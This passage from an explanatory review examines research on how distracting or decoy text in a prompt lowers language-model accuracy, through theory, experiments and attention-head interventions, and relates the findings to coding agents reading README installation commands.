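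The paper defines three terms. *Context poisoning* is a loss of accuracy caused by adding text that doesn't change the correct answer; the term doesn't imply an attack. *Score aliasing* occurs when a distractor's score is within a small margin of the right passage's. The *effective distractor count* is the number of distractors with a realistic chance of scoring that high, which can be far smaller than the number of passages.

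The main theorem sets an upper limit on accuracy.

```
accuracy <= base + (1 - base) × q^N

base = the highest accuracy possible when too little
       attention reaches the right passage
q    = the chance that a given distractor scores too low
       to take that much attention away
N    = the effective distractor count
```

If the base is zero and each distractor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring too high, accuracy can't exceed 90% with 100 effective distractors or 37% with 1,000. The right passage needs a larger lead to keep accuracy up as distractors accumulate, but going from 100 distractors to 10,000 raises the necessary lead by only roughly 41%. A model that is somewhat better at judging relevance could therefore handle a much longer text, which may partly explain why long-context scores have risen so fast.

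The theorem assumes that there is one right passage and that its score has a fixed maximum. It also assumes that the distractors' scores are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the model does no better than the base once attention on the right passage drops below a threshold. Ghaffari and colleagues tested the assumptions about scores on two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3 8B, and found that they don't hold exactly, though the highest distractor scores were fairly close to the predicted values in five of six comparisons. They describe the theorem as a diagnostic tool that can't predict a particular model's accuracy.

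### Experiments with decoys

The first main experiment hid a fact among sentences from an old novel, along with several decoys that used the same phrasing but gave different values. GPT-4o found the right value in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten trials each with 300, 500 and 1,000. All of its wrong answers were decoy values.

This is weak support for the theorem. Even if length made no difference, there would be about a 15% chance that none of the six errors fell in the shortest texts. The experiment also seems to have lengthened the texts by adding more of the novel while keeping the decoys, so the effective distractor count, which is the quantity in the theorem, may hardly have changed. When Ghaffari and colleagues fitted their formula to the results, they got a base of 78%, far above what a model would get by guessing among several decoys.

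The second main experiment is more relevant to documentation because it kept the prompt length constant and changed the kind of distractor. The prompt had 300 records, and the model had to answer a question such as which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon, a character in fantasy novels.

| The other 299 records | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes about unrelated objects | 100% | 100% |
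| Other kinds of facts from the same fictional world | 100% | 100% |
| The castles of clearly different characters, in identical wording | 88.9% | 96.7% |
| The castles of characters with the same surname | 100% | 98.3% |

Records with the same wording did more harm than records on the same subject. Tidetable's two installation commands are also worded alike. But only Claude's drop to 88.9% was statistically significant, and it comes from four errors in 36 answers. Over a third of the requests to Claude failed for technical reasons, so the questions it did answer may not be typical. A third model, Gemma 3 12B, gave similar results, but 96% of its requests failed.

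When GPT-4.1 made a mistake, it still cited the right record. It had found the passage but extracted the wrong answer, so better retrieval wouldn't have helped.

A further test seems to reproduce the steep first drop. Ghaffari and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B a sentence containing a secret code among 50 distractors and varied how many of the distractors were decoys. They ran 15 trials for each number of decoys.

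| Decoys among the 50 distractors | Accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 7% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |

The decoys differed from the right sentence only in the code, so nothing in the text showed which code was right. The model did about as well as guessing, which also produces a steep drop followed by a long flat stretch. A curve of that shape therefore isn't enough to show that attention is responsible. The same caution applies to *The First Drop of Ink*, although there the right passage could be told apart from the others.

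### Keeping only the best matches

Ghaffari and colleagues also tested filtering, and their results partly agree with those of Gao and colleagues. They had GPT-4.1 answer 100 questions, each of which required two passages from texts of up to 512,000 tokens. The model then answered again using only the 16 passages that a keyword search ranked as most similar to the question.

The full text did no measurable harm up to 32,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, the model answered 57% of the questions correctly with the full text and 59% with the selection. The selection raised accuracy from 59% to 71% on the 79 questions for which it included both necessary passages, but for the other 21, the filter had removed something the model needed, which cancelled out most of the gain. Keeping 192 passages instead of 16 raised overall accuracy to 64%, though the improvement over the full text was still not significant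 (p = 0.09).

A keyword search keeps the passages that most resemble the question, so the distractors it kept were probably the hard ones. The selection still helped when it included the right passages, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that much of the benefit of filtering comes from shortening the text. But their advice to put precision before recall has a drawback, because the selection can leave out the right passages.

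### Heads that lose track of the question

The most direct evidence comes from changing attention inside a model. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta et al., 2026) studied how irrelevant text weakens an answer that a model gets right without it. Given "The capital of Germany is", a model should continue with "Berlin". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the model's score for "Berlin" by 1.1, although the sentence doesn't suggest another capital. Putting "The capital of France is Paris" in front instead raised the score by 1.8, presumably because it shows what kind of answer to give.

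To find the heads involved, the researchers gave every head an intrusion score.

```
intrusion score
  = average over many questions of
      attention to the irrelevant text
      × loss of direct support for the right answer

(a gain in support counts as zero)
```

They call the heads with the highest scores intrusion heads. These heads attend to the irrelevant text and support the right answer less than they do without it. Most of the lost support came from a weaker contribution by the rest of the prompt, mainly the question. The heads also promoted words from the irrelevant text, but copying "computers" into the answer in direct opposition to "Berlin" was not the main cause. The weaker contribution partly fits the idea of competition, since attention weights add up to 1 and a head that attends to computers has less left for Germany.

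An earlier study, *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025), found "entrainment heads", which promote words that have already appeared in the prompt, and greatly reduced the effect by switching them off. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this search for heads covered only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. In that model, none of the top 20 intrusion heads was among the 36 published entrainment heads, so distraction may involve several mechanisms. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) also notes evidence that mechanisms in language models can overlap and be partly redundant, so switching off one set of heads may leave others doing the same thing.

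### How much accuracy the intervention restored

Kukreja and colleagues selected about ten intrusion heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, excluding heads that retrieve useful information. They then blocked the selected heads from attending to the surrounding text at the point where the model produces its answer. Softmax redistributed the freed attention to the rest of the prompt.

They tested this on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. For example, adding an irrelevant sentence to maths problems cut Mistral 7B's accuracy from 66% to 38%. Blocking the heads raised it to 51%, restoring 46% of the lost accuracy. The table gives the average share restored on each task, along with the results of a second intervention, which replaced the model's internal state at the answer position with the state from a run without the distractors.

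| Task | Blocking about ten heads | Replacing the internal state |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with irrelevant calculations | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| Maths problems with an irrelevant sentence | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| Questions that need two Wikipedia passages | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| Medical questions with irrelevant abstracts | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 97.6% |

The second column is less impressive than it looks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers replaced the state at layer 30 of 32 with the state from a run without distractors. By that layer the model has almost finished working out its next token, so the replacement comes close to copying in the other run's answer. Blocking the heads is a better test because the model still has to produce the answer itself.

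The first column has problems too. The paper's appendix gives 45.3% for the medical questions instead of 63.3%, apparently because it averages over a different set of conditions. With that figure, the overall average would be 52.4%. With eight distracting Wikipedia passages, blocking the heads raised Llama's accuracy from 18% to 47%, but with four it left Llama's accuracy unchanged and slightly lowered Qwen2.5's. On the two question-answering tasks, all the published percentages without blocking are even numbers, as they would be with 50 questions, but many of those with blocking are odd. The researchers may therefore have used different numbers of questions with and without blocking.

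The same experiment offers little support for a steep first drop. Averaged over the four models, accuracy on the Wikipedia questions was 63.5% with no distracting passages, 62% with two, 41.5% with four, 25% with six and 20.5% with eight. Most of the decline came between two and six passages. These prompts were much shorter than Gao and colleagues', so the pattern may depend on prompt length or on how misleading the passages are.

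It is also unclear whether the method would help an agent. Most of the tests used base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, while agents use models that have. In the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, blocking ten heads had a negligible effect, raising the right answer's score by 0.006 after a short irrelevant text and lowering it by 0.017 after a long one.

Someone also has to specify which part of the prompt to block, because the method doesn't determine what is relevant. If the software around an agent could identify tidetable's contributing section as irrelevant to the Dover script, it could leave the section out.

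### Whether attention explains the answer

Researchers disagree about what attention weights reveal. *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) found that very different sets of weights could produce practically the same prediction, so a high weight on a word doesn't prove that the word was responsible. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, altered the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention is a noisy guide to which inputs matter. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the sceptics' formal arguments are wrong and that the effective part of attention does have a causal role in tasks that depend on context.

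These positions are compatible with the conclusion that attention can cause a model's answer, but researchers have to change the attention to test whether it did. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review of this debate, also treats intervention as stronger evidence than observing attention weights.

Of these three studies, Kukreja and colleagues' has the best evidence that attention to irrelevant text lowers accuracy, at least in small models, because accuracy often recovered when they blocked that attention. Gao and colleagues show convincingly that replacing filler with hard distractors lowers accuracy, since they controlled the text, but their evidence that attention is the reason is mostly correlational. Ghaffari and colleagues don't measure attention in their main experiments.

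### Two commands in a short README

None of these studies observed an agent reading documentation. The models only answered questions from a prompt that someone had prepared.

The softmax formula suggests that distractors affect a README differently from a very long text. Suppose only tidetable's two installation commands compete, and the right one scores 1 higher. Its weight is then 1/(1 + e^-1) = 0.73, so it still gets most of the attention. If the wrong command scores 1 higher instead, the right one's weight falls to 0.27. With so few passages, the result depends mostly on which command scores higher, and hardly at all on the number of distractors.

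In FastAPI's case, the wrong command may have scored higher because its section matched the request so closely. If so, removing other text from the README wouldn't have helped.

The FastAPI failure may also have had nothing to do with competition for attention. If Installamatic hadn't opened `requirements.txt` before it wrote its first Dockerfile, the README couldn't have drawn its attention away from the right command.
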